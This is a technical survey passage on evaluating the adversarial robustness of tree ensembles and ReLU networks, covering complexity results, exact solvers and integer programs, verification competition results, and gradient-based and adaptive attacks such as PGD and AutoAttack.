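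Defenders sometimes keep several networks so that the attacker doesn't know which one will answer, but the worst-case loss is still hard to compute. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, study an attacker who chooses among several perturbations at random. In their example, moving a point left fools one network and moving it right fools the other. No single move fools both, but an attacker who picks between the moves with a coin toss achieves an expected error rate of 1/2 whichever network the defender uses. Gross and colleagues prove that deciding whether a random attack can reach a given loss on a labelled data set is NP-hard, even when the data set has only one point.

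### Attacks are easy to check, robustness is not

Finding an attack may take very long, but checking one takes only a single prediction and a test that the changed input belongs to A(x). There is no similarly short evidence that an instance is robust. The obvious proof lists the prediction for every member of A(x), and that list is usually far too long to check.

The class coNP consists of problems whose "no" answers have evidence that is quick to check. "Is this instance robust?" is in coNP because a successful attack proves that the answer is "no". Marro and Lombardi note that for ReLU classifiers the problem is coNP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. Barceló and colleagues prove the same for the attacker with a fixed list of binary features, but checking robustness against that attacker takes polynomial time for linear classifiers and free decision diagrams. If every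 robust instance of a ReLU network had a short proof of its robustness, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most computer scientists think is as unlikely as P = NP. Particular instances can still have short proofs, and the certificates in use today depend on that.

A lower bound on the error rate under attack is easier for other people to verify than the exact value. Suppose an evaluator reports that the rate on 10,000 test instances is at least 0.4. Publishing 4,000 successful attacks proves it, and anyone can rerun them in seconds. If the evaluator reports that the rate is exactly 0.4, each of the other 6,000 instances also needs a proof that no attack exists, and some of those proofs may be too long to write down.

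### Approximate answers can be hard too

For arbitrary tree ensembles, the reduction from 3-SAT also rules out a fast way to approximate the error rate under attack with a guaranteed margin of error. The error rate in that reduction is either 0 or 1, so a fast method that was always within 0.49 of the true value would tell the two apart and so solve 3-SAT. A bigger test set doesn't help, because it could consist of a thousand copies of the same instance.

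A similar argument applies to the maximum output of a ReLU network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating this maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Even an approximation that is off by a factor of a million must distinguish a maximum of 0 from a positive one, and deciding whether a network's output can ever be positive is already NP-hard.

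The size of the smallest successful change is also hard to approximate closely, though the known result does not rule out rougher approximations. Suppose a program guarantees that no attack smaller than r exists, when the smallest one really has size r₀. The guarantee is correct if r is at most r₀, and useful if r is not much smaller. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, when size means the sum of the absolute changes, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to come within a factor of about ln n for every network with n neurons, unless P = NP. This factor is about 7 for 1,000 neurons and 14 for a million. Because the theorem is about guarantees that hold for every network, a method may do much better on the networks that people actually train.

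### Small budgets and few inputs

With a fixed budget of K flips, enumeration takes polynomial time, but K is in the exponent, so d features need roughly d^K predictions. If an algorithm's running time were 2^K times the size of the classifier, five flips would take only 32 times as long as reading the classifier once. Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm of this type, whose running time may grow very fast with the parameter but where the exponent of the input size does not depend on it.

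Vertex cover is fixed-parameter tractable, since it can be solved in time proportional to 2^k times the size of the graph. The reduction from vertex cover therefore doesn't show that computing the exact value is hard for small budgets. To show that, it is better to reduce from clique, the problem of finding k vertices that are all joined to each other. Clique is also NP-complete, but most researchers believe it is not fixed-parameter tractable.

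Clique can be translated into a boosted tree ensemble. Again each vertex is a binary feature that starts at 0. Each vertex has a stump that outputs 1 if the vertex has been flipped and 0 otherwise. Each pair of vertices with no edge between them has a tree of depth 2 that outputs −1 if both have been flipped and 0 otherwise. The ensemble predicts the positive class if the total is at least k. An attacker with k flips can reach k only by flipping k vertices that are all connected to each other, which form a clique. A ReLU network can compute the same penalties with one hidden unit, max(0, x_u + x_v − 1), for each missing edge. So an algorithm that kept K out of the exponent for either type of classifier would also keep it out for clique.

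Theorists sort problems of this kind into levels, called the W-hierarchy. Clique belongs to the first level, and higher levels are presumably harder. Barceló and colleagues use a variant of this hierarchy to relate the difficulty of changing a network's output with at most K flips to the network's depth. For networks with 3t + 3 layers, the problem is at least as hard as every problem in level t and belongs to level 3t + 7. If the levels are distinct, the problem is strictly harder for 36 layers than for 6. Their proof covers networks whose weights have few digits compared with the number of neurons.

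Another natural parameter to keep small is the number of inputs. A ReLU network is linear on each of a finite number of regions, so an evaluator can list the regions and solve one linear program in each. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 5,051 regions when it has two inputs, but can have about 19 trillion when it has ten. Froese and colleagues asked whether a cleverer method could avoid this growth, a question that had been open since 2025.

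Listing the regions is almost certainly close to the best possible method. For a fixed number of layers, they prove that any general algorithm needs time that grows at least like n raised to a multiple of d, where n is the number of hidden neurons and d the number of inputs. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. If the number of layers can grow, the problem is NP-hard even for a fixed number of inputs. For tree ensembles, the problem is easy under a ‖·‖∞ attacker when the number of features is fixed.

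### Finding a robust model

Marro and Lombardi prove that choosing a classifier's parameters, as a developer must, is even harder than evaluating a fixed classifier. They ask whether a ReLU network has any valid set of parameters for which no attack within ε changes its prediction on one particular input. They require valid parameters because a network that always gives the same answer is trivially robust.

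In robust training, the developer must determine whether parameters exist for which the prediction holds under every attack, whereas an attacker must only determine whether a successful attack exists. Even checking a proposed set of parameters is coNP-complete. Marro and Lombardi show that the developer's problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that would be in NP if computers could solve any NP problem in a single step. Most theorists believe that this class is strictly larger than NP. If so, robust training would remain hard even with an instant exact evaluator.

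Marro and Lombardi suggest that this explains why attackers keep breaking published defences. It may be part of the explanation, but a worst-case theorem can't establish that, and a defence can also fail because its designers tested it against weak attacks.

One proposed defence uses this computational difficulty against the attacker. The defender runs an exact attack on every input the classifier receives to check whether the prediction is robust. This requires solving an NP-hard problem for each prediction, but an attacker who wants to get past the check with changes larger than ε faces a Σ₂ᴾ-hard problem.

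Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, explains these differences by counting how often "exists" and "for all" alternate in the question. Sälzer and Lange's on-and-off argument is the simplest case of Sontag's 1985 theorem about such alternations. Wurm's main new example is the backdoor, a pattern hidden in a network during training that makes it give the attacker's chosen answer on any input that carries the pattern. A network has a backdoor if there exists a pattern that works for all inputs. Deciding whether there is one is Σ₂ᴾ-complete when the pattern is made of a limited set of values, so a polynomial number of robustness checks can't settle it under the usual assumptions.

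Wurm shows that verification becomes harder, even for networks without any ReLU units, when the weights are uncertain, for example because hardware faults corrupt them. Unknown weights then multiply unknown values inside the network, so the equations are no longer linear. He also cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification is PSPACE-complete for networks evaluated with a limited number of digits, as on real computers, when the specification refers to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

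### What hardness leaves open

If P = NP, every problem in this section up to and including the Σ₂ᴾ-complete ones has a polynomial-time algorithm. Few researchers expect that, so the more important limitation is that the theorems concern the hardest classifiers in a class. The trees and networks in the proofs are constructed from formulas and graphs rather than trained on data. Marro and Lombardi say they chose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise in practice.

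NP-hardness also describes how the work grows as classifiers get larger. It doesn't determine how hard the exact value is to compute for any one classifier. A network with many thousands of neurons might still be easy if most of its ReLU units stay on or stay off for every input the attacker can reach.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives evidence against the idea that hard networks depend on perfectly matched weights, and that a little randomness of the kind training introduces would make them easy. An adversary picks a network with weights between −1 and 1, and then every weight and bias receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. Soltanalian proves that no exact method has a polynomial expected running time on all such networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly.

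In an ordinary reduction, the noise could change the answer, because thousands of small errors could add up to more than the difference between a "yes" and a "no". Soltanalian therefore uses a stronger fact about 3-SAT, that it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas in which all clauses can be true together from formulas in which at most 90% can. His network has four ReLU units per clause, and its highest output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. For 600 clauses, the highest output is 200 in the first case and at most 180 in the second. With the threshold at 190, the noise would have to shift the output by at least 10 to change the answer, which happens with probability at most e⁻⁷⁵.

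So the difficulty doesn't depend on perfectly tuned weights. But the adversary still picks the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian states that the theorem doesn't show typical trained networks to be hard. Despite their own reduction, Kantchelian and colleagues computed exact smallest attacks in the same paper, on a boosted ensemble trained to recognise handwritten digits.

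## How far do exact solvers get in practice?

Kantchelian and colleagues could find exact attacks because an exact solver rarely has to check attacks one at a time. It takes a group of inputs and computes a bound, a score that no input in the group can exceed. If even that score would leave the prediction unchanged, the solver discards the whole group.

Suppose an ensemble adds the outputs of two trees and predicts +1 when the total is at least 0. An instance with the correct label −1 has the value 6 for some feature, and the attacker can change that value to anything from 4 to 8. The first tree outputs 2 if the feature is at most 5, and −3 otherwise. The second outputs 2 if the feature is above 7, and −3 otherwise.

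Each tree outputs at most 2 within the attacker's reach, so the simplest upper bound on the total is 4, which is too loose to show whether the instance is robust. The solver therefore splits the range at 5. For values up to 5, the first tree outputs 2 and the second outputs −3, so the total is −1. For values above 5, the first tree outputs −3 and the second at most 2, so the total is at most −1. The total stays below 0 in both cases, so the instance is robust.

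This method is called branch and bound. The solver keeps splitting the groups it can't discard until it finds a successful attack or has no groups left. With trees, the splitting has to end, because every tree's output is eventually constant within a group and the bound is then exact. If an attacker can flip 30 named features, the first split makes two groups of about 537 million versions each, and one good bound can discard a whole group. If the bounds are poor, the solver ends up checking tiny groups one by one. The hardness results imply that no solver can avoid such slow cases altogether unless P = NP.

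### Tree ensembles as integer programs

Kantchelian and colleagues left the branching to a commercial solver. They translated the search for the smallest successful change into a mixed-integer program, which is a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. There are four kinds of variable:

- A feature variable f for each feature, equal to its value in the changed input.
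- A test variable a for each test "this feature is below t", equal to 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false.
- A leaf variable r for each leaf, equal to 1 if the changed input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise.
- A distance variable b for each feature, which limits how far the feature has moved.

Constraints tie these variables together. For a test, they can be written as

t(1 − a) + f_min · a ≤ f ≤ (t − γ)a + f_max(1 − a)

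where f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest possible values of the feature and γ is a tiny positive number. Setting a = 1 forces f below t, and setting a = 0 forces it to be t or more.

For a leaf that an input reaches only if two tests are true, the constraints are r ≤ a₁, r ≤ a₂ and r ≥ a₁ + a₂ − 1, so r is 1 exactly when both tests are true. If the path requires a test to be false, 1 − a replaces a. If the ensemble's total for the original input is negative, the misclassification constraint is

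Σ v · r ≥ 0

where v is the output of each leaf. Finally, −b ≤ f − x ≤ b holds for every feature, and the solver minimises the sum of the b's. For the ‖·‖∞ norm it minimises the largest b instead. To count changed features, the program makes each b either 0 or 1. The Euclidean norm needs squares, which make the program harder to solve.

One solution gives the smallest change that fools the ensemble, which shows whether the ensemble can be fooled within any given limit. An evaluator who cares about only one limit can add it as a constraint and check whether any solution exists. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* points out that this is potentially much easier.

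The program is not much bigger than the ensemble. For 100 trees of depth 6 on images of 784 pixels, the formulas of Kantchelian and colleagues give at most 14,268 variables and 58,969 constraints. The slow part is solving it. A typical solver first lets the whole-number variables take fractions, which leaves a much easier linear program. This cannot make the smallest change larger, so the result is a lower bound. The solver then picks a variable that came out as a fraction, say a = 0.4, and splits the problem into two cases, a = 0 and a = 1.

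That first bound can be very loose. Chen and colleagues computed it for boosted trees robustly trained to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest ‖·‖∞ change needed to change the prediction averaged 0.264, but the bound from allowing fractions was only 0.019. The solver has to close most of that gap by branching.

Kantchelian and colleagues report solving times from a few seconds to 30 minutes per instance. Chen and colleagues ran the same method on ordinary boosted trees. Their average times ranged from about a hundredth of a second on breast cancer data to 68 minutes on HIGGS, a particle physics dataset, with 6 minutes on digits and 19 minutes on images of clothes. On the slow datasets, they tested 50 instances instead of 500. At ten minutes per image, a test set of 10,000 images would take 69 days on one machine.

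### Tree ensembles as overlapping boxes

Chen and colleagues also turned the problem into a search for cliques. Their method translates an ensemble into a graph, the reverse of the translation used in the hardness argument for small budgets.

An ensemble of T trees adds up the outputs of T leaves, one from each tree, and each leaf covers a box of inputs. The attacker can produce a combination of leaves only if their T boxes share a point within the attacker's reach. Chen and colleagues draw a graph with a vertex for each leaf within reach and an edge between two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. The combinations the attacker can produce are then exactly the cliques of T vertices. An attack exists if the leaf outputs in some clique add up to the wrong prediction.

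Checking pairs of boxes is enough, because if every two boxes overlap, all of them share a point. This isn't true of all shapes. The three sides of a triangle meet in pairs at the corners, but no point lies on all three. On any one feature, each box covers an interval. The interval with the highest lower end overlaps the one with the lowest upper end, so the highest lower end is below the lowest upper end, and all the values between them lie in every interval. Choosing such a value for each feature gives a point that all the boxes share. Under the ‖·‖∞ norm the attacker's range is also a box, so the same argument covers it, but it would not cover a Euclidean ball.

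If each tree has n leaves and there are d features, the exact search takes time

min { O(n^T), O((2Tn)^d) }

The first term counts the combinations of leaves. The second counts the cells that the boxes cut the input space into. Each of the Tn boxes has two ends along each feature, so each feature has at most 2Tn places where a box starts or stops, which gives roughly (2Tn)^d cells. For 100 trees of 16 leaves and only two features, the second term is about 10 million. With 784 pixels, both terms are too large to be useful.

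For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues merge the trees in small groups. Within each group, they list the combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap and find the highest total. They then add the groups' highest totals without checking whether boxes from different groups overlap. The sum is an upper bound on the true maximum. It tightens as they merge more trees and becomes exact once all the trees are in one group. In the two-tree example, the separate trees give a bound of 4, and merging them gives the true maximum of −1.

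They tested this on an ensemble of 200 robustly trained trees that classify the MNIST digits. With each pixel free to change by up to 0.2, the method proved 78% of the test images robust. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for the integer program. But this faster version stopped at groups of four trees, so it gives only a bound, not the exact value. The ensemble's robust accuracy is at least 78% and could be higher.

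### Bigger forests and repeated searches

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (July 2025) measured how long SCIP, an open-source solver, took to solve the integer program on random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths from 3 to 9. The time grew exponentially, or like a high power, in both the depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees cut the time by a factor of 10 to more than 1,000. If the growth follows a power law, the time rises at least in proportion to the number of trees, and in some cases faster than its cube.

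However, the study set the attacker's limit separately for each forest, so that attacks succeeded on about 10% of the instances the forest classified correctly. On the more complex datasets, deeper forests reached that rate at smaller limits. The times therefore reflect both the forest's size and the limit.

A solver normally starts from scratch on every instance. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, save time by reusing what earlier searches found. On handwritten digits and on Webspam, they generated 10,000 attacks and found that fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of them. Their method uses this pattern as follows:

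1. Attack a first batch of instances and count how often each feature changes.
2. Select the 5% of features that change most often, and test statistically whether attacks restricted to them miss too many successes. If so, expand the selection to 10%, 20%, 30% and finally 40%.
3. For each new instance, freeze all the other features and cut away the branches that the attacker can no longer reach.
4. Run the solver on this smaller ensemble with a short time limit.

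Any attack found this way also fools the full ensemble, because the frozen features keep their original values. A failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists, since an attack might require changing a frozen feature. The "pruned" version stops after a failed search, while the "mixed" version then runs the full solver and so keeps its guarantee.

Cascioli and colleagues report speed-ups of 7.7 times on average and up to 35 times for their approaches. The speed-up should be smaller for an exact measurement, because only the mixed version can prove an instance robust. For a robust instance, the short search always fails, so its time is added to that of the full search.

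### Neural networks

The same integer programs can describe ReLU networks. Suppose a unit computes y = max(0, z), and z stays between a negative number l and a positive number u for every input within the attacker's reach. One variable a, equal to 0 or 1, records whether the unit is on:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

These constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. If z can't change sign, the unit is always on or always off, so it doesn't need the variable a. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake used this approach in 2019 to compute exact error rates under attack for networks that classify MNIST digits.

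Most of the leading solvers now have their own branch and bound, which runs on graphics processors and often splits on whether a unit is on or off. Take a network with one input and the score

1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

that predicts the positive class when the score is at least 0. The instance is at x = 0, where the positive class is correct, and the attacker can move x by up to 1. Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so the first bound on the lowest score is −0.5, which is inconclusive. If the first unit is on, x is at least 0, so the second unit outputs 0 and the score is at least 0.5. If the first unit is off, x is at most 0 and the score is again at least 0.5. One split proves the instance robust.

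Research teams have compared their solvers at the annual VNN-COMP competition since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and running out of time scores nothing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of one tool, PyRAT, as "complete" for ReLU networks, meaning that it always reaches a yes or no given enough time. The competition measures how often the tools reach an answer within a time limit, usually of seconds or minutes.

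Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the main-track winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%. A tool that two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple entry, which runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting, solved 1,551. The organisers count it as taking part in only 17 of the benchmarks, so the lack of splitting may not explain the whole gap.

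The overall share hides large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases | Time limit per case | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
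| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 480 seconds | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |

Almost a third of the cases come from the sentence classifiers, which have only 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units. Without them, the winner's share is 91%. But the photograph benchmarks based on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet leave out images that a quick bound could settle, so those percentages understate how many ordinary test images the solver could handle.

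Solvers have improved a lot on the collision-avoidance networks. Each network has 300 ReLU units, so trying every on-and-off pattern would mean solving about 10⁹⁰ linear programs. In the original experiments, some cases took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 cases within the time limit, many of them in a few seconds. It helps that these networks have only five inputs, because solvers can split the input ranges instead of the units.

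A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its cases are to settle. The solver settled every case for a network of 138 million parameters, although some of those cases let the attacker change only a single pixel. It settled fewer than two thirds of the cases for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The number of units that can switch under the attacker's allowed changes matters more. One benchmark tests this directly by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function with more switching units, which makes the same question harder to answer.

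Another benchmark consists of random 3-SAT formulas translated into ReLU networks, much as in the hardness proofs. The formulas are small, with at most 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100 cases.

Finding attacks can also be much easier than proving robustness. For the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, all 36 of the winner's answers were attacks, and no tool proved any case robust.

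### Wrong answers

An exact solver can still give wrong answers if its program has bugs, and some of the competition's tools did give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues report that 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner were wrong or lacked a valid attack. Rounding can also cause errors, because many solvers assume exact arithmetic while a real network rounds at every step. A score very close to the threshold can therefore fall on either side of it.

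False claims of robustness are the hardest errors to catch. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the winner reported 123. Nobody produced an attack that contradicted ACT, but the benchmark's designers had removed the images on which a standard attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound tools. ACT was wrong ten times on other benchmarks. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every claim of robustness.

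### When the solver runs out of time

If a solver can't settle some instances, the evaluator can only give a range for the error rate under attack. Suppose the test set has 200 instances. The classifier gets 50 of them wrong, either without an attack or under an attack that the solver found. The solver proves 130 robust and runs out of time on the other 20. The true error rate is then between 50/200 = 0.25, if all 20 are robust, and 70/200 = 0.35, if none is.

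Dropping the 20 undecided instances would give 50/180, or about 0.28, but this assumes that they resemble the rest. There is no reason to expect that, because they were the hardest for the solver.

The competition report gives a larger example. Its designer ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images for six networks trained to be provably robust. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out, but the timeouts were unevenly spread. The table shows two of the networks, which classify small colour photographs and differ in width. The attacker can change each brightness value by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

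| Network | Clean accuracy | Proven robust | Timed out | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The standard network's proven share is almost six percentage points higher, but the ranges overlap, so the wide network could still be the more robust of the two. The 1,433 timeouts on the wide network alone used more than 16 days of computing time without resolving this.

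## How is the loss bounded when it cannot be computed exactly?

When a solver runs out of time, the attacks and proofs it has already found still give a range for the error rate under attack. Cheaper methods can provide both ends of such a range without an exact solver. A search for attacks gives the lower end, and certificates, which are proofs that no member of A(x) fools the classifier, give the upper end:

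share with a known attack ≤ error rate under attack ≤ share without a certificate

Here is a small example in which all three numbers differ. An ensemble adds the outputs of two trees and predicts +1 when the total is at least 0.

| Feature value | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 4 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| above 4, at most 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| above 5, at most 6 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
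| above 6 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The test set has four instances, at 3.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 9, all with the correct label −1. The attacker can move each by up to 2 in either direction. Only values above 4 and up to 5 fool the ensemble. The attacker can reach them from 3.5 and 6.5 but not from 7.5 or 9, so the error rate under attack is 2/4.

A crude search might test only the two ends of the attacker's range. Starting from 6.5, it finds a damaging value at 4.5. Starting from 3.5, it tests 1.5 and 5.5 and misses the damaging values between them. This search gives a lower bound of 1/4 on the worst-case loss.

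One crude way to certify an instance is to add up the highest output each tree can give within the range. For the instance at 9, the sum is −2 + 1 = −1, which proves it robust. For the instance at 7.5, each tree can output 1 somewhere between 5.5 and 9.5, so the sum is 2 and the proof fails, even though no single value makes both trees output 1. The proof also fails for the instances at 3.5 and 6.5, which are in fact not robust. Three of the four instances have no certificate, so the upper bound on the loss is 3/4.

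In much of the literature, an attack gives an upper bound and a certificate gives a lower one, the reverse of the bounds they give on loss. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, for example, measures the smallest change that fools the classifier. Finding that 4.5 fools the ensemble shows that the instance at 3.5 needs a change of at most 1, though it actually needs just over 0.5. The bounds are also reversed for robust accuracy, because it is one minus the error rate.

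### Following the gradient

For neural networks, most searches use the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each feature changes. Software can compute it for all features in a single backward pass through the network. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every feature by the full limit ε in the direction that raises the loss:

z = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

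For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the exact worst attack. In a ReLU network, the direction that raises the loss can change along the way. Take a network with one input and the score

max(0, x − 0.6) + max(0, 0.6 − x) − 0.2

that predicts the positive class when the score is at least 0. The instance is at x = 0, where the score is 0.4 and the positive class is correct, and the attacker can move x by up to 1. The score falls as x rises from 0, so FGSM jumps to x = 1. But the score has been rising again since x = 0.6, and at 1 it is 0.2, so the attack fails.

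Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_{i+1} = Proj(x_i + α · sign(∇L(x_i, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves any point outside the attacker's set to the nearest point in the set. With α = 0.25, the score falls to 0.15 after one step and to −0.1 after two, and the attack succeeds. Evaluators usually repeat the search from several random starting points, because different starts can lead to different peaks of the loss.

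PGD can still miss attacks, so a failed search is weak evidence that none exists. For several years this misled researchers trying to build robust networks.

### Defences that had only stopped the search

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them made the gradient useless without making the network much more robust. Some included a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some ran the input through so many stages of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

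Attacks can get around each of these obstacles. Many defences first clean up the image with a function g that has no gradient but changes the image only slightly. The attack runs the image through g as usual, then computes the gradient as though g had left the image unchanged. This gives a slightly wrong direction, but it is good enough over many steps. If the defence is random, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. If gradients vanish, it rewrites the problem in terms of other variables.

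Accuracy fell to 5% or less for five of the seven defences, and to 9% and 55% for the other two, under attacks that stayed within the designers' own limits. Some of these figures are for the defence alone, without the adversarial training its designers had proposed adding. The training method of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences with usable gradients, kept an accuracy of 47%.

Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of a failing search:

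- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack that can only query the network does better than one with full access to it.
- Random sampling finds attacks that the gradient search missed.
- Raising the attacker's limit doesn't raise the success rate.
- Some instances survive even when the attacker may change the input without limit.

None of these results could occur if the search found the true maximum. For example, an attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with an image of something else, so the attack should always cause an error. An evaluator can therefore run these checks without knowing the true error rate. Passing them doesn't prove that the search found the maximum, because it can fail in other ways.

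By 2020, researchers tested nearly all new defences against "adaptive" attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen such defences and broke them all with existing techniques. The defences' designers had mostly reused attacks that worked against earlier defences and had not adapted them enough.

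One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to 0. Tiny changes to the image then alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient describes it only very close to the image. The designers intended this, and reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, for a network that also had adversarial training.

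Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40, but the loss fluctuated wildly instead of climbing. They then plotted the loss near some test images, found it flat between sudden jumps, and concluded that they needed to estimate the gradient over a wider area. Their final attack averaged the gradient at 20,000 random points around the image before each step. This reduced accuracy to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves without the defence.

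Another defence was designed to detect attacks instead of resisting them. It added noise to each image and rejected the image if the network's scores changed too much. Its designers claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks, but PGD tends to produce images about which the network is unusually confident, and the detector had learned to recognise those. Tramèr and colleagues searched for changed images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, even after noise, and the detector caught none of them.

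### A standard set of attacks

Tailored attacks take skill and time, and a defence's designers have little incentive to make them strong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run without adjusting settings. An image counts as an error if any of the four succeeds on it. Two are versions of PGD, the third looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and the fourth makes random changes in square patches without using a gradient.

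Their versions of PGD correct two weaknesses. The first is the usual attack's fixed step size, which can make the attack fail if chosen badly. Their versions start with steps of 2ε. At certain checkpoints, they halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, then resume from the best point so far.

The other weakness is the loss itself. Most attacks maximise the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If someone multiplies all of a network's scores by 1,000, its predictions stay the same, but that probability can become so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to 0. The search then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein use cross-entropy in one version of PGD and a different loss in the other:

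DLR = −(z_y − max { z_i : i ≠ y }) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. With scores of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000 it is still −0.5. It becomes positive only when the network is wrong.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-randomised networks from published defences. For 48 of them, it found a lower accuracy than the designers had reported, and for 13 of those the accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower. For the remaining network, it was 0.03 points higher. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for some of the networks, with the attacker allowed to change each brightness value by up to about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

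| Defence published by | Clean | Reported under attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, DLR | Random squares | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

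In the third row, an evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy version would have measured a robust accuracy of 89.48% for a network whose true robust accuracy is 0. In the fourth row, the attack that doesn't use gradients did best, which is one sign that a gradient search is failing.

That fourth defence, k-Winners-Take-All, kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 0.16% under the tailored attack of Tramèr and colleagues. The two teams may not have tested the same copy of the network, but they allowed perturbations of almost the same size, so the difference supports Tramèr and colleagues' view that nobody can fully automate such attacks. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

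AutoAttack scores are still widely used. The package page of RobustBench, a library of robust image classifiers, lists an AutoAttack score of 59.53% for one CIFAR-10 network. Croce and Hein measured the same figure in 2020, after the network's designers had reported 62.5%.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the field's history as a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. It considers adversarial training still robust in practice, but says that it scales poorly to larger models, lowers clean accuracy, and gives little protection against types of change that the training didn't cover. Research on tabular data has a similar history on a smaller scale, since mined constraints seemed to protect models until *CaFA* used a better search.

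### Searching a tree ensemble

A tree's output is constant within each leaf's box and jumps at the edges, so the gradient is 0 almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it. General-purpose attacks that only query the classifier work on trees but tend to get stuck. The attack in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* therefore searches over leaves instead of feature values.

Every input reaches one leaf in each tree, and this list of leaves determines the prediction. The attack begins with any input that the ensemble misclassifies, however far it is from x, and works back towards x:

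1. Write down the leaf that the current input reaches in each tree.
2. Consider every list that differs in only one tree and whose boxes still share a point.
3. Among the lists that give a wrong prediction, choose the one whose shared region comes closest to x, and move to the nearest point in that region.
4. Repeat until no such list brings the input closer.

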